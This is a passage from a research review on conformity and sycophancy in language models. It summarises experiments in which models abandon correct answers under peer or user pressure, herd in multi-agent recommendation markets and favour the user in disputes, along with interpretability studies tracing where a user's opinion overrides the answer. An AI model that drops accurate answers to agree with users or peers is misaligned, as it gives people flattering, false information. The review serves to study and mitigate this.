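| Four wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

(The full cave rates are slightly higher, because models sometimes switched to a different wrong answer.)

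Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has no good reason to keep. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers that models had kept after seeing one wrong peer answer. Models still changed 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA when they saw four wrong peer answers.

Peers were less persuasive when they declared certainty and slightly more persuasive when they gave a reason with no content. A single peer with the right answer cut the rate of switching on SimpleQA from 71.0% to 54.9%, while a single peer with a different wrong answer hardly helped. The model therefore needed to see the correct answer, not just disagreement among its peers. One way to make sure it can is to collect the peers' answers before they influence each other.

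On MMLU, the share of correct answers that models abandoned when a unanimous group disagreed varied enormously. DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat gave up 83.7% of its correct answers, and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat only 1.8%. Model size didn't predict this share, but models that were more accurate alone abandoned a smaller share. The pattern was even stronger across subjects, and models kept far more of their correct answers in subjects they knew well. On SimpleQA, where a model either remembers the fact or doesn't, even Yi abandoned 63% of its correct answers.

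### The price of standing firm

Several prompts make models conform less. Hussain and Nielbo tested six methods, each with both unanimously wrong and unanimously right peers, except that the first method has one peer dissent. Without any of these methods, the models' resistance on MMLU was 74.9% and their receptivity was 59.6%. The table shows how each method changed these figures.

| Method | Resistance (points) | Receptivity (points) |
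|---|---|---|
| One of the peers gives another wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Focus on the question and ignore how the others put their answers | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Be a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Change your answer only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Work through the question step by step first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

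The first five methods all increased resistance only by reducing receptivity. On a graph of one against the other, these methods and the untreated models fell close to a single downward line, which Hussain and Nielbo call the *resistance–receptivity frontier*. The same happened on the other two question sets. Hussain and Nielbo had written the fifth instruction to make models judge the answer on its merits, but it fell on the line too. A model that must answer at once has only its own inclination and the peers' answers to go on. The instruction can shift the model's trust from one to the other, but it gives the model no information about which is right.

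The instruction to reconsider saves 7.9 of every 100 correct answers that face unanimously wrong peers, but loses 15.3 of every 100 corrections that right peers could have made. It therefore raises accuracy only if correct answers facing unanimously wrong peers are almost twice as common as wrong answers facing right peers.

A model that disagrees with all of its honest peers is usually wrong. Suppose the model and its four peers are each right 70% of the time on two-option questions, and their errors are independent. The model will be right and all four peers wrong on 0.6% of the questions, and the model will be wrong and all four peers right on 7.2%. Shared errors would change these numbers, but keeping its own answer would still be a poor policy in many ordinary groups. That policy makes more sense when someone may have planted the peers' answers.

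Reasoning first was the only method that raised both averages, though both changes could have been due to chance. The effect was clearer when Hussain and Nielbo separated the 20 MMLU subjects in which a model can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, from the 37 that mostly require recall. In the first group, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In the recall subjects, it changed neither by more than 1.3 points. On GPQA, whose questions these models can seldom work out, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0.

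Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into two kinds after seeing the pattern across the question sets. A rater who knew nothing of the study later sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. This makes it unlikely that they chose the categories to fit the pattern, but a new set of questions would be a better test. The estimate for receptivity is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

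The models did this reasoning with the four peers' answers already in view, so it was not private. Hussain and Nielbo advise designers to have an agent derive its answer before it sees its peers' answers, wherever it can complete the derivation. They inferred this from their results but didn't test it. Private reasoning might do better because the peers' answer can't influence it, or it might make the model more likely to stick with a wrong derivation.

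The experiments also did not test models that reasoned without seeing peers' answers, because the models that worked alone answered without reasoning. Reasoning presumably lets a model solve some mathematics questions that it gets wrong when it answers immediately. If the peers were right, each such correction would count as receptivity, even if the model had ignored them. The final answers would still be better, but because reasoning helped the model solve the questions rather than improved its judgement about when to listen.

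### Peers with a record

In those experiments, the model had not seen its peers answer earlier questions. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a test that includes such a history in some versions. It contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language, and the tested model always answers after six scripted peers. In the versions with a history, the peers first answer several other questions together with the model, and nobody tells the model whether those answers were right.

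The results below are averages for five models, including GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1, on questions that each model had answered correctly alone.

| Peers' earlier answers | Peers' answer now | Cave rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong | 23.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 31.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 47.2% |

Wrong peers were more persuasive when they had a good record. But the models lost the most correct answers when six peers with a bad record gave the same correct answer that the models would have given alone. The smallest Llama 3.1 model lost 91% of its correct answers this way. This anticonformity is just as unhelpful as conformity. A model that could see its own earlier answer might notice that the peers agreed with it. BenchForm doesn't test that, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that in real use, agents may answer before they see other agents' answers.

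The researchers also asked models to double-check their answers after giving them. When the peers had a good record, this lowered the rate at which Llama 3 70B gave in to them from 44.4% to 22.8%, but raised Qwen2-72B's rate from 30.5% to 45.0%. When Qwen reconsidered, it tended to drop its answer and join the majority. Double-checking after seeing others' answers can therefore make a model either less or more likely to give in to them.

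The size of the majority mattered more than the length of the record. With a bad record, Llama 3 70B's cave rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the number of agreeing peers dropped from six to three. Cutting the earlier rounds from five to one lowered it only to about 62%.

### Current models and the choice of a word

Most of the models in these studies are small or old. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026) tested six recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The questions had no single right answer. Each of ten sentences had a blank that several words could fill, as in "the ____ destruction of the rainforest".

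Each model first filled each blank 100 times, in separate conversations. GPT-6 Luna's most frequent word for the rainforest was "relentless". The model then chose from four options another 100 times, and the researchers recorded how often it picked each word. They then added a list of other participants who had all chosen the same word, one that the model picked less often. The *conformity shift* is the rise in the share of trials in which the model chose that word. If it picked the word 10% of the time alone and 40% of the time after seeing the list, the shift is 30 percentage points.

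With ten other participants, the average shift depended on how close their word was to the model's favourite:

- 49 points if it was another word that the model had used in at least 5% of its own attempts
- 30 points if the model had never used it but it gave the sentence nearly the same meaning
- 24 points if it kept only part of the meaning
- 0 points if it gave the sentence a largely different meaning.

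All six models shifted in the first three cases, and none shifted by more than 2 points in the last. For words the models already used, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One other participant produced an average shift of 22 points, and going from five participants to ten made little difference.

These shifts are not cave rates, because a model that swaps one suitable adjective for another has made no mistake. Following the group may even be sensible when the options are equally good. The results do show that recent models still respond to others' choices, mainly when their own preference is weak. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this. A recorded private answer would at least let anyone detect such drift by comparing the latest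 answer with the first.

### The Music Lab, with people and with models

A scripted group puts the same pressure on every model. In a real system, the pressure builds up from earlier answers, as in an information cascade. Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied this with people in the 2006 Music Lab experiment. Participants visited an online market with 48 songs they didn't know and could download the ones they liked. The researchers ran eight separate copies of the market in which visitors saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and a ninth in which they saw no counts.

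The download counts made popular songs more popular and success harder to predict. A song could win in one world and do poorly in another with the same songs and the same kind of visitors. Both effects were stronger when the website listed the songs in order of popularity. Over time, the better songs tended to recover. A later analysis found that in 15 of the 16 worlds with counts, downloads in the second half of the experiment matched the ranking from the world without counts more closely than downloads in the first half did.

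In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs and gave the models titles and lyrics instead of sound. Each agent had an invented persona with its own musical tastes. The agent chose four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

For each model, 1,440 agents did this without seeing any other agent's recommendations. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw the running counts beside the titles, which were in random order. In eight more, the titles were listed by popularity. In all, 168,480 agents took part, and each world contained copies of only one model.

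To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of the recommendations in a world with counts, *p*, with its share in the independent world, *q*. They added up *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all the songs. The sum is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. Every model diverged, and the average was about nine times the human figure when the counts appeared in random order and four times when popular songs came first. Reasoning models diverged less than the others. GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

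The outcome also depended heavily on the early agents' choices. The first 30 agents' choices predicted the rest of a world's recommendations better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models when popular songs were listed first and for 12 when the order was random. The models' worlds also didn't reliably correct themselves as the human ones had. With popular songs first, the match with the independent ranking improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change was near zero. A longer run might have turned out differently.

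The counts could influence an agent twice, first when it chose which lyrics to read and again when it judged them. A song whose lyrics no agent chose to read could not be recommended, however good it was. When agents could read 12 sets of lyrics instead of four, the herding became weaker but did not disappear. So some of the herding happened because agents never read certain lyrics, and asking them to judge more independently would not have fixed that.

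The comparison with people is rough, since the people heard real recordings, chose how many to sample and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. Taste also has no correct answers, so the experiment measures how far a group strays from its members' independent judgements, which could themselves be poor. Those judgements were at least stable, since each song got nearly the same share of recommendations in both halves when Hashemi and colleagues randomly split a model's independent agents in two. The eight worlds that showed the counts produced noticeably different results from one another, so a designer who wanted one consistent ranking from these models could have had it by hiding the counts until every agent had finished.

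## Experiments with language models that see a user's opinion

A single user can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer, though some models are far more susceptible than others. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a confident false claim added to the end of the prompt. The claim was worded to suit the subject, such as "As an experienced physician, I am confident that option B is correct." GPT-5 chose the user's option 4% of the time, GPT-4 80%, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters 94%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. The models were less swayed in elementary mathematics than in most subjects, and more swayed in international law. This resembles the difference Hussain and Nielbo found between derivation and recall when the opinions came from peers.

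GPT-5's low figure shows that a model can resist a false claim without first recording a private answer. The experiment can't show whether answering first would have helped the models that gave in more often, because they always saw the claim before answering.

### An objection before or after the answer

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of a user objecting before and after a model answers. They tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics problems and medical questions, first recording what each model answered alone. A scripted user then argued against that answer at one of four strengths. The weakest objection was bare disagreement, the next added a claim of expertise, the third a made-up justification and the last a fake citation.

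On the mathematics problems, the models changed their answers 61.75% of the time when the objection came first and 56.52% of the time when it came after the answer. Most of the changes were improvements, because the user argued for the right answer whenever the model had been wrong. But the models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 8.13% of cases when the objection came first and 3.54% when it came after the answer. On the medical questions, the order made no significant difference.

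At the two weakest strengths, only the early objection names an answer, so the mathematics results, which appear to favour answering first, may partly reflect naming rather than timing. Gupta and colleagues used a late objection that also names an answer to measure the two effects separately. They tested three small open models, partly on multiple-choice questions and partly on the original mathematics and medical questions, which call for free-form answers. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of replies that matched the user's answer.

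| Model and format | Naming an answer | Objecting before the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (could be chance) |

Results for Qwen2.5-3B show how the original comparison can mislead. In that comparison, the early objection was 31.4 points more persuasive than the late one, but this combines a 45.7-point gain from naming an answer with a 14.3-point loss from objecting early. When the user named the same answer in both conversations, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama followed the user more often if they had already answered. An objection may carry more weight when it criticises something the model has just written. Qwen3-4B followed the user less often if it had already answered, and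 its private answer gave it real protection on multiple-choice questions.

In the free-form test, naming an answer raised the share for Llama by nearly 50 points at the two weakest strengths, but by only a few points at the other two, where both objections name an answer anyway. The published 5-point gap pools all four strengths, so naming could account for some or all of it. Gupta and colleagues don't estimate how much, because they tested different models from those in the original study.

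The original figures also depend on which model grades the replies. *FIGS* (2026) describes a rerun on 400 of the questions with a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at the strongest level of objection. GPT-4o graded the replies as sycophantic on 23.2% of the questions, compared with 10.0% when a Gemini model did the grading. Changing the grader therefore moved the result by more than twice the published effect of timing, though the comparison between early and late objections would still hold if the grader erred equally often on both.

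Early and late objections can also produce different rates of sycophancy because researchers count different things. When the false claim comes with the question, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a medical study with 1.2 million trials, counts every wrong answer that agrees with the claim. When the claim comes later, it keeps only the conversations in which the model's first answer was right, and counts reversals. Suppose a model working alone would get 70 of 100 questions right and happen to choose the user's wrong answer on 10 of the others. The first method counts those 10 as sycophancy, although the user had no effect on them, and the second leaves them out. Fanous and colleagues avoid this by comparing the model's answers in both orders with a recorded answer, but a model that answers again after an early objection may also give a different answer by chance.

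Small details of wording can matter as much as timing. Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction about reply format out of the objection and into the original question, also changing its wording slightly. On 36 questions that two of the models had both answered correctly, this raised the cave rate of Qwen2.5-3B by 19.0 points and lowered that of Qwen3-4B by 7.8. Answering first is therefore not a dependable defence by itself. It helps some models and makes others more likely to cave, at least when the private answer to a multiple-choice question is just a letter with no reasoning.

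### The same counterargument as a follow-up or side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, kept the counterargument the same and changed how they presented it to the model. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and three from Meta's Llama family, answered questions from five question sets and wrote out their reasoning. When two models disagreed, Kim and Khashabi used one model's reasoning to challenge the other's answer. The challenged model was right in about half of these pairs, and its challenger was right in the rest.

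In the follow-up version, a user challenges the model's answer with a different one. In the side-by-side version, a single prompt gives the model both answers and asks it to choose the more accurate one. Models chose the challenger's answer 56.1% of the time in the follow-up version and 43.6% of the time in the side-by-side version. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest gap (86.0% against 56.5%). Only GPT-4o-mini chose the challenger's answer less often in the follow-up version (37.6% against 46.1%).

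Half of the challenges were right, so a lower rate of switching isn't better in itself. On average, the eight models gave up 45.2% of their right answers and 66.4% of their wrong ones after the follow-up, compared with 31.1% and 55.7% in the side-by-side comparison. They therefore separated right from wrong slightly better in the side-by-side comparison, where the two rates differed by 24.6 points instead of 21.1.

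If half of the answers are right at the start, accuracy on the disputed questions rises by half of that difference, or 12.3 points with the side-by-side comparison and 10.6 with the conversational follow-up. The gains are close because the side-by-side comparison preserves many more right answers but also leaves more wrong ones in place. By the break-even rule, the follow-up lowers accuracy once a model is right on more than about 59% of the disputed questions, and the side-by-side comparison does so above about 64%. A strong model that disagrees with a weak user could easily be above both figures.

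The experiment doesn't show what makes the follow-up more persuasive, because the order of the answers and their attribution change together. In conversation, the challenge comes second and is attributed to the user, whereas in the side-by-side format both answers appear together and neither is attributed to a user. Labelling one of the side-by-side answers as the user's would help to separate these explanations.

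Kim and Khashabi also varied the wording of the follow-up.

| Form of the challenge | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| Follow-up, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| Follow-up, half of the reasoning removed | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
| Follow-up, answer only, formal wording | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
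| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

In every version, models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, so they were never simply obeying. More reasoning made the formal challenges more persuasive and helped the models tell good challenges from bad ones. But the most persuasive message, "The answer should be C", contained no reasoning and persuaded the models 84.5% of the time. A formal message that also gave only the letter persuaded them 24.1% of the time.

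Kim and Khashabi attribute this to casual assertiveness, but there may be other explanations. The model could take "should be" as a correction from someone who has the answer key, which would be a good reason to switch. Also, only the formal message asks the model to take its "prior analysis" into account. If that reminder made the difference, pointing a model back to its own reasoning considerably protects it from abandoning correct answers, though it also stopped the models from correcting most of their mistakes.

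### Showing or hiding the model's first answer

Kumaran and colleagues directly tested whether it matters if a model can see its earlier answer. The advice in their experiment supposedly came from another language model, not a user, but a designer who collects private answers must also decide whether to keep them visible to the model.

The main experiment asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, for the latitudes of cities. A typical question asked it to choose between 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers recorded the model's choice and confidence, then asked the question again with advice from a second model. They described the second model as "known to have 70% accuracy", or gave another figure between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first choice, opposed it or was blank. When Gemma answered again, its first answer was either visible or hidden. Gemma answered 2,000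 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

The researchers made up the advice themselves, without a second model, by filling in whichever answer the condition called for. Opposing advice therefore always contradicted Gemma, even when Gemma was right, so the accuracy of the final answers is uninformative. The experiment can still show whether Gemma gave the advice as much weight as the advice's stated accuracy justified.

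When advice opposed its first answer, Gemma changed its mind 39.2% of the time if it could see that answer and 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden. To judge which figure was more reasonable, Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer that starts from Gemma's initial confidence and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in the answer 25.3, and an adviser with 70% accuracy says 16.8. The odds on 25.3 fall from 4 to 4 × 3/7 = 12/7, so the ideal observer ends up 63% confident and keeps the answer. If Gemma ends up 33% confident, its confidence is 30 points lower than the ideal observer's.

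The score is the average of these differences across all questions. With the answer hidden, it was −0.300, meaning that Gemma's confidence fell on average about 30 points more than the advice warranted. With the answer visible, it was +0.086, so Gemma was slightly overconfident but much closer to the ideal. Most of the extra changes of mind when the answer was hidden were therefore excessive deference.

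In the hidden condition, Gemma also changed its answer more readily than an ideal observer, which would switch only if its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. When the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 96%. When the adviser was 50% accurate, which is chance on a question with two options, Gemma still switched more than half the time if its confidence was below 77%.

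Gemma's good score with its own answer in view came from two errors that happened to cancel, not from better judgment. The first error was counting its own opinion as new evidence. When the advice was blank, the model was almost perfectly calibrated with its answer hidden (a score of 0.001) but 21 points too confident with the answer in view, even though it had received no new information between the two answers. Kumaran and colleagues call this *choice-supportive bias*, the psychologists' term for a similar error in people. The second error worked in the opposite direction. Opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, compared with 1.1 times for agreeing advice.

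They don't cancel in every model.

| Model | Changed its mind, answer shown | Changed its mind, answer hidden | Score, answer shown | Score, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% | +0.086 | −0.300 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% | +0.007 | −0.338 |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% | −0.250 | −0.312 |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% | – | – |

o1-preview has no scores because OpenAI did not make the probabilities behind its answers available. GPT-4o almost never changed its answer when it could see it and got no advice, but opposing advice strongly swayed it whether or not its answer was visible. All four models are from 2024 or 2025. If a newer model is less swayed by opposing advice, keeping its private answer in view might only make it stubborn.

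Further experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it never gets wrong, and its answer was sometimes replaced with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it was not just copying the answer it appeared to have given. Another experiment used invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The bias was about as strong, which is evidence against the idea that Gemma favors the visible answer simply because it relies more on text in the context than on knowledge from training.

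In the third, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared. Gemma changed 33.2% of the answers when it could see them and 31.3% when it couldn't. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks to an answer only if it is its own. But the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which is some reason to give that model's answer less weight.

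How a designer labels a private answer may matter as much as whether the model sees it. The answer shown was only a letter, without the reasoning behind it. A model that could see its reasoning could check it, and might have less need for a bias towards its own choices.

### A copy that doesn't know which side is the user's

Kumaran and colleagues hid the model's own answer, whereas Christian and Mazor varied which party in a dispute was the user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates over whether to wash up straight after a meal or leave the dishes to soak. Every prompt contains both parties' full accounts, one headed "My side of the story" and the other "Their side of the story", and the model has to pick "You" or "Them". The researchers swapped the labels so that each party was the user half the time, and also swapped the order of the accounts. A model that judged only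 the accounts would support the same party whichever label that party had.

One experiment tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B on 60 disputes and measured support in logits, the logarithm of the odds that a model gives to a reply. Making one party to a dispute the user raised GPT-4.1's support for that party by an average of 9.34 logits, which multiplies the odds by more than ten thousand. In Qwen the rise was 16.10 logits, and all 60 disputes moved in the user's favour. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

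None of the three instructions to be fair eliminated either model's bias. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 logits when it was told not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. The last two instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, but the first reversed it, leaving the model biased against the user by 5.94 logits.

A related experiment in the same paper helps explain why asking a model to pretend it doesn't know something is a poor substitute for withholding the information. The models made 65 kinds of yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with or without the person's race and gender in the prompt. When the prompt included those details and no instruction to ignore them, GPT-4.1's answer differed from the one it gave without them by an average of 3.85 logits. The difference grew to 9.24 when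 the prompt asked what it would have decided had it not known the person's race and gender. It was 7.25 when the conversation included a version of the case without those details and the model was told to consider only that version. Qwen showed the same pattern. Some of these instructions reduced the average bias for or against particular groups, but they moved individual decisions further from what the model would have said without the details.

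Consulting a copy of the model that isn't told which side is the user's avoids the difficulty. For the disputes, Christian and Mazor relabelled the two accounts with random letters, as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", and asked a fresh run of the same model to judge them. They then showed the model this verdict in the original conversation, as if it had asked for one, and measured which side it took. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%. The remaining bias towards the user was much smaller than under any of the instructions alone, but still statistically significant.

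Both models followed the copy more readily when it sided with the user. GPT-4.1 followed it 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The reported rates for Qwen are 94% and 89%, which can't both be right if the overall figure is 85%, but the direction is the same. Christian and Mazor call the cases where the model overruled the copy knowing sycophancy, since the model had seen an unbiased answer and still chose the user. A simpler reading is that the label "My side" was still in the context and kept influencing the answer, even though the copy's verdict strongly counteracted it. Either way, the copy's verdict is on record, so anyone who reads it can see when the model departed from it.

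The models were poor at blinding themselves. They could use a tool to send a prompt to a fresh copy, but Qwen almost never did so in the disputes. GPT-4.1 used the tool in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the instruction, and most often when it had no instruction about bias. When the models did call a copy, they often left out information it needed. A designer who wants blinded answers should therefore have the program collect them, which requires an extra run for each question.

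None of these disputes has a correct answer. The experiment measures whether a model favours the user. A blinded copy could be impartial and still judge the dishes badly. The experiment also can't show whether a copy's verdict would make a model more accurate on questions of fact.

### When the user's opinion is evidence

Blinding loses no useful information in a dispute over dishes, because being the user doesn't make someone more likely to be right. On a factual question, though, the user's opinion may be informative. By the earlier Bayesian calculation, a model that is right on 70% of two-option questions should switch if it disagrees with an independent user who is right on 80%. If the user is right on only 60%, the model should keep its answer, with about 61% confidence. A blinded copy gives the same answer in both cases, so a program that always used that answer would fail to switch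 when the better-informed user disagreed.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that factual sycophancy is a by-product of a model's useful ability to revise its answers when the context brings new information. They think models should do this, but go wrong when they give an unsupported opinion too much weight. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly on its own. This time, the prompt included a sentence endorsing a wrong option, attributed to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

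The models adopted the wrong option far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. The user had more influence than an anonymous third party. Models followed a source more often when the prompt described it as having a better track record. When a user and a credible source backed different wrong options, models that switched mostly sided with the source. The pattern was similar when the claim came after the model had answered. A reasoner that treated each claim as evidence would behave roughly this way, but the results don't show that the models gave any claim the right weight.

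Shapira and colleagues tested whether sycophancy weakens when the user can't see the answer, as it should if it is a bid for the user's approval. They told the models either that the user would read the reply or that only an independent grader would, and that the user could never find out what it said. In both cases the prompt said that only factual correctness counted. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in each case. The models could answer questions about who would see the reply, and they used that information in a small points game where it affected the best choice, so they had not simply overlooked it. Giving a model a private place to answer therefore does little good if the user's opinion comes with the question.

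Sycophancy seems to come mostly from the early stages of training, in which models learn to continue text and follow instructions, though many researchers blame the later stage that rewards replies people prefer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy, including the one by Fanous and colleagues, on saved versions of three small open models from successive stages. On every test, each model already showed at least 92% of its final sycophancy before preference training began. In later training, two of the three models became less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one when a user objected.

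If deference to users and openness to evidence have a common cause, suppressing one may also reduce the other. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong and had the user or the source endorse the right answer. These questions made up half of the set. Claude Opus 5 deferred to users much less than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting their answers 21% of the time compared with 78%. But it also adopted only 27% of the answers from a trustworthy source, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

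A model that could tell correct suggestions from false ones would have adopted half of them. Opus adopted 27%, so it accepted at most 54% of the source's correct answers, while Sonnet adopted 98%, so it accepted at least 96% of the false ones. Sonnet's choice is more defensible than that sounds, since a model with no better information has good reason to believe a textbook. Prompts that warned against sycophancy lowered both rates, even though they mentioned only the user. This is much the same tradeoff as the resistance–receptivity frontier seen with peers.

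Sycophancy and accepting credible corrections also depend on some of the same weights. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Shapira and colleagues identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal should most reduce sycophancy while least affecting other abilities. Setting them to zero made the models less sycophantic on new questions and new wordings, and left their general performance almost unchanged. It also made them less likely to accept corrections from credible sources when their first answer was wrong. A separate search for weights that support updating from such sources, using prompts without a user's opinion, found about a third of the same 1,000. Repeating the original search with new examples found 70% to 85% of them, so the overlap between the two behaviours is substantial but far from complete.

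Getting a private answer from a blinded copy would not change those weights. The program could collect that answer first, then show the model the user's view and any reasons the user gives. For questions with right answers, the closest test of this is Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparison, which presents an answer the model reached alone next to a challenge to that answer. But the comparison removes the user's name from the challenge, along with any sign of how much that user is likely to know.

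## Whether the private answer survives inside the model

A model that switches its answer from Madrid to Rome after seeing another view may still have Madrid, or the facts that lead to it, somewhere in its internal state. Or the other view may have prevented the model from forming that answer. If the answer survives and something overrides it at the end, the later reasoning may be sound up to its conclusion, and anyone checking the model can compare that conclusion with a written record made earlier. If the other view changes the reasoning itself, any step the model takes after seeing it may be unreliable.

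### How researchers read an internal state

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). At each word, every layer updates a long list of numbers, the model's internal state at that point. The state after the last layer determines the next word. Anyone who has the model's weights can save and study these numbers.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal state. Researchers run the model on many questions with no one else's view in the prompt, save its state at one layer, and train the probe to identify the right option from that state. They then apply the probe, without retraining it, to runs in which someone pushes a wrong answer.

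Another method, the *logit lens*, needs no training. It takes the state at an intermediate layer and feeds it straight into the model's final step, which turns a state into word probabilities. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

Neither method can show what causes an answer, so researchers also use *activation patching*, which copies a state from one run of the model into another. They run the model once on the question alone and once with a wrong opinion added. At one layer, they copy the state at the prompt's last word from the first run into the second, then let the second run finish. If they do this at too early a layer, later layers can still pick up the opinion from the prompt, and the answer stays wrong. If they do it after the opinion has entered the state, the copy removes the opinion and the right answer returns. The first layer where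 copying restores the right answer is where the opinion entered.

### Where a user's opinion comes in

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models MMLU exam questions that began with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The option was always wrong. On average the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time, and the figure for single models ran from 46.6% to 95.1%. (These figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway.)

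The researchers then used the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B. Up to about layer 16, no answer had much of a lead, with or without a user's opinion in the prompt. After that, the right answer pulled ahead in the runs without an opinion. In the runs with one, the user's answer pulled ahead and was dominant by about layer 19. The right answer never gained a strong lead at any layer in those runs, so it doesn't look like it formed and then lost, despite the paper's title.

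Wang and colleagues swapped Llama's internal states between runs with and without the user's opinion. Inserting a state from an opinion-free run cut agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. They made the swap at layer 32, the model's last, which is close to swapping finished answers, so the results give little evidence about where in the model the opinion took effect.

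Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced more precisely where a user's opinion changes the answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on science questions that each model answered correctly alone but got wrong when a user named a wrong option. As a control, they exchanged the letters of two options without adding an opinion, which gave the model a good reason to give a different letter. In Llama, swapping internal activations between the original and relabelled versions had no effect before layer 17, where the model looks up its answer. Swaps that removed the opinion began to have an effect at about layer 12. The opinion is therefore already present when the lookup starts, and it steers the lookup towards the wrong option.

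In Llama, most of the opinion's effect passes through a few *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Replacing the output of four of Llama's 1,024 heads with their output from runs without the opinion cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. In the other two models, the effect is spread over more heads.

In one variation, the model first answered correctly, and then the user disagreed and named another option. Eight of the ten attention heads with the largest effects were the same as when the user included the opinion with the question. This suggests that a private answer that is only a letter doesn't change how these models process a user's opinion.

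When the user only asked whether the model was sure, without naming an alternative, the overlap fell to four heads in ten. Several of the heads that mattered only in this case carried the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. If so, the private answer survives inside the model as an answer to avoid.

### Looking for a premise instead of the answer

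Peers' answers seem to affect the model at a similar depth. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 400 humanities questions that it had answered correctly on its own with more than 80% confidence. When three other models all argued for the same wrong option, it switched to that option on 75.75% of the questions. Replacing its internal state at layer 18 or later with the state from a run without peers restored 96% of the probability that the right answer had lost.

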